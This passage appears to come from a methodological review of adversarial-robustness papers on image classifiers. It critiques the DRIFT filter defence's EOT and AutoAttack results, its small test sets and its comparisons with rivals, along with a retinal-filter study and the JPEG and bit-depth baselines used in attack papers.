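| DRIFT | BPDA and EOT | 60.19 | 53.68 | 57.22 | 64.17 |

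With AutoAttack included, DRIFT keeps 51% to 64% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, and the paper quotes these figures when discussing the table. But EOT alone lowers accuracy further on every network. DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so the attacker can use their true gradient, which BPDA replaces with a worse one. The lowest figures, 48% to 55%, come from AutoAttack with EOT.

Those figures are still too high, because the attack averaged only five random draws per step. Guesmi and Shafique also tried 10 and 20 draws with PGD on ViT-B/16:

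| Budget | 5 draws (%) | 10 draws (%) | 20 draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.55 | 64.50 | 60.79 |
| 4/255 | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 |
| 8/255 | 37.51 | 24.81 | 18.47 |

At 4/255, accuracy drops by 19 points as the number of draws rises from five to 20, and the increase from 10 to 20 still accounts for almost six of those points. The best available upper bound on ViT-B/16's accuracy is therefore 38.57%, not 64.17%. If the other three networks lost as much accuracy, their PGD scores would fall to between 29% and 35%.

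Five draws are probably too few because, with four equally likely filters, they miss at least one filter about 77% of the time, while 20 draws miss one about 1% of the time. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, the attacker can compute one gradient through each filter instead of sampling, which gives the exact average and takes less work than five draws. An evaluator could also pass each attacked image through all four filters and count how many lead to the right label.

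Even an attack that averages gradients exactly over all random draws may not be the strongest. *DiffHammer* found that this averaging made EOT attacks on diffusion purification ineffective, and it proposed concentrating on the draws that are easiest to fool. DRIFT's training deliberately creates conflicting gradients, so it may cause the same problem. *DiffHammer* also warns that testing each image once understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit it. If an image fools only one of DRIFT's four filters, an attacker who submits it four times has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once.

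Guesmi and Shafique checked for obfuscated gradients by comparing the change in loss predicted by the gradient with the change they measured, and found close agreement. This is good evidence that the gradients are neither zero nor wrong. But the paired measurements used the same random draws, so the check doesn't show whether the averaged gradient works well against a new draw.

#### Images and impossible results

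In the paper's table of static attacks, nearly all the JPEG and BaRT scores on ResNet-v2, DeiT-S and ViT-B/16 are multiples of 1/189. The twelve scores in the full test of random draws, which also covered a budget of 1/255, are each 0.05 or 0.06 points below such a multiple. Both patterns suggest a test set of 189 images, fewer than one for every five ImageNet classes. If so, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about seven points either way.

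The scores in different rows may not all come from the same images. Most of DRIFT's static scores on Inception-v3 are multiples of 1/600, which suggests 600 images, while JPEG's clean scores on the same network fit 189 images. DiffPure's scores fit neither number and may come from a separate evaluation.

Some of the static results can't be right as printed. With JPEG compression at quality 50, ResNet-v2 has an accuracy of 44.97% on clean images but 65.61% under FAB. Lowering the quality from 75 to 50 reduces clean accuracy by only two to three points on the other three networks, but by 18 points on ResNet-v2. The clean figure is probably wrong, and the adaptive table repeats it.

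The AutoAttack results need similar caution. Guesmi and Shafique say they used the standard configuration with 40 steps, but the standard configuration uses 100. DiffPure on ResNet-v2 scores 40.93% under AutoAttack and 36.43% under PGD, so the supposedly stronger suite did less damage. The same is true of adversarial training on Inception-v3, which scores 7.3% under AutoAttack and 2.4% under PGD.

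#### The rivals

*DRIFT* claims to outperform the best adversarial training and diffusion defences, but its table gives the weakest evidence for these two comparisons. The paper says DiffPure's row is empty because there wasn't enough memory to compute the full gradient, but the paper's own BPDA attack uses the identity instead and doesn't need that gradient. That attack would probably have overestimated DiffPure's robustness, so a surrogate chain or checkpointing would have been a better choice.

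Lee and Kim's surrogate attack had already reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet to 38.71% at the same budget. DRIFT's 38.57% with 20 draws is almost identical, but it was measured on a different network under a different attack, so neither defence has been shown to be stronger.

The adversarially trained networks score far below published results. On ResNet-v2, ordinary adversarial training scores 3.12% under AutoAttack, and the best of the three adversarially trained versions scores 24.63%. RobustBench lists three ResNet-50 networks at 26% to 35% under the same perturbation budget, and its ImageNet leader, a larger vision transformer, reaches 59.68%. The paper tested no adversarially trained version of either transformer. The "EOT" label makes no difference to an ordinary adversarially trained network, because it has no randomness to average over.

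Another table compares DRIFT with randomised smoothing, which can prove that no change below a given $L_2$ size will alter the label. On ResNet-50 at an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, randomised smoothing has a certified accuracy of 56.00%, while DRIFT has 65.13% accuracy under attack. The certified figure is a guaranteed minimum and the figure under attack is an upper bound, so randomised smoothing could be the more robust of the two. Guesmi and Shafique warn against treating the two figures as equivalent, but they still report that DRIFT leads by 9.1 to 19.5 points. The figures in their table give a lead of 7.5 to 17.7 points.

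JPEG's 0% score on all four networks passes these checks and agrees with Räber and colleagues' results. BaRT's low scores are similarly reliable for the five-operation version in the adaptive test. DRIFT's speed advantage over DiffPure is also credible, at 0.0004 seconds per image compared with 5.5 to 17.

DRIFT is also clearly harder to attack with five-draw EOT than filters trained without the gradient separation. In the paper's own test on ResNet-v2, removing that part of the training lowered accuracy from 53.78% to 3.70%. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that DRIFT beats diffusion purification and adversarial training. There seems to be no independent evaluation of DRIFT yet. The obvious next test is an independent one that attacks all four filters together.

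### The same baseline at different strengths

Two papers from 2026 used JPEG and bit-depth reduction at very different strengths:

| Setting | Step between permitted values | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit colour | 36 levels | Yue and colleagues |
| 6-bit colour | 4 levels | Liang and Pun |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 8 for the flat-tone pattern | Yue and colleagues |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 3 for the flat-tone pattern | Liang and Pun |

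The JPEG steps are for brightness in the common encoder.

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter based on the electrical links between light-sensitive cells in the eye. The filter simulates one cell per pixel for 300 milliseconds, lets neighbouring cells exchange current, and uses each cell's peak voltage as the new pixel value. Yue and colleagues trained three kinds of network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images processed with this filter, and did the same with JPEG compression and 3-bit reduction in its place.

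Under PGD at 0.03, accuracy with the retinal filter was 47.52% for ResNet50, 68.41% for VGG19 and 43.61% for Inception V3. With JPEG or 3-bit reduction, it was about 10%. Training on images with random black and white specks raised accuracy with the retinal filter to 83.09% for ResNet50 and 84.98% for Inception V3, but improved accuracy with JPEG and bit-depth reduction little or not at all.

The attack fails the third check because Yue and colleagues computed the adversarial images on each network without its filter, then filtered them before classification. In the same comparison, the attack on the adversarially trained network targeted its whole defence.

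The scores also show one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one. On the speck-trained ResNet50, 30 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03 left accuracy at 83.09%, while a single FGSM step with half that budget left it at 75.71%.

Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a differentiable network and computed the gradient through it. This attack succeeded, and they concluded that the filter probably masks the true gradient. They suggest that biological vision may benefit from a similar arrangement, because the visual cortex sends no feedback to the retina. An attacker who has a copy of the software filter, however, can compute its gradient.

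A ranking against saved images may still be valid, but only for the baseline settings used, here JPEG at quality 75 and 3-bit colour. Guo and colleagues used those settings on large ImageNet photographs, and the best settings for small greyscale pictures may differ. A baseline setting that doesn't suit the data makes a new defence look better by comparison. Testing each baseline at several settings, and reporting clean accuracy beside each score, would remove this advantage.

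The description of bit-depth reduction also needs checking against the code. The printed formula multiplies and divides by $2^N$ inside the rounding function, so the factors cancel and every pixel becomes pure black or white. This is probably a misprint, but a reader who used the formula as printed would test 1-bit images instead of 3-bit ones.

Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, made the opposite choice. They propose an improvement to transferred attacks on networks that label every pixel or locate objects, and they test whether its advantage remains after quality-90 JPEG compression and reduction to 6-bit colour. Their attacks can change each pixel value by up to 10/255. At 6 bits, a change of 10 levels becomes about 8 or 12, so the attack reaches the network almost intact. At 3 bits, the same change would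 vanish for nearly three-quarters of evenly spread pixel values and grow to 36 levels for the rest.

The mild settings therefore favour the attack, and the results are consistent with this. Liang and Pun measure the overlap between predicted and correct regions on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and average it over nine networks. The average is 66.20 on clean images and 6.61 under one of their improved attacks. Under that attack, JPEG raises it to 7.60 and 6-bit colour raises it to 6.63.

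These low scores are sound evidence that the two filters, at these settings and this budget, don't protect the tested networks. They don't show that stronger compression would fail against the same images, and they aren't direct evidence about image classifiers. Liang and Pun also don't give a clean score with either filter switched on, so the table doesn't show how much the filters lower performance on clean images.

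### Defences as obstacles in attack papers

Liang and Pun use filters to test their attacks. The improved attacks do more damage than the originals, both with and without a filter. This conclusion holds even though the filter settings are mild, because both versions are tested against the same filters. Ranking the filters would require a different experiment.

The same distinction applies to *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a black-box attack called JAD and tests it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. JAD trains a diffusion model to produce adversarial images. Its training examples come from PGD and a related attack on two known networks, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Maps of the image areas that both networks respond to guide the training. The trained model turns a clean image into an adversarial one without using the target's gradients.

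The attack then does not adapt to a filter in front of the target. If JAD's images succeed, the attack can get past that filter without information about it. If they fail, the result shows a limit of JAD but does not establish how strong the filter is, because an attacker who knew about the filter could include it when making the training examples.

How much such a table can support depends partly on the attack budget. Li and colleagues state the usual limit on pixel changes, but their method limits how much a compressed code can change, and a decoder then rebuilds the image from that code. A small change to the code doesn't guarantee a small change to every pixel, so the reader needs the measured distance between the original and final images. Encoding and decoding can also alter a picture when the attacker changes nothing. Encoding and decoding clean images would show how many errors this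 causes by itself.

The second thing to check is how the paper counts success. Suppose a filter makes the classifier mislabel 10% of clean images. If the attack's success rate counts every wrong label, up to ten percentage points of that rate may come from the filter rather than the attack. An attack paper can avoid this by counting only images that the defended system labels correctly before the attack.
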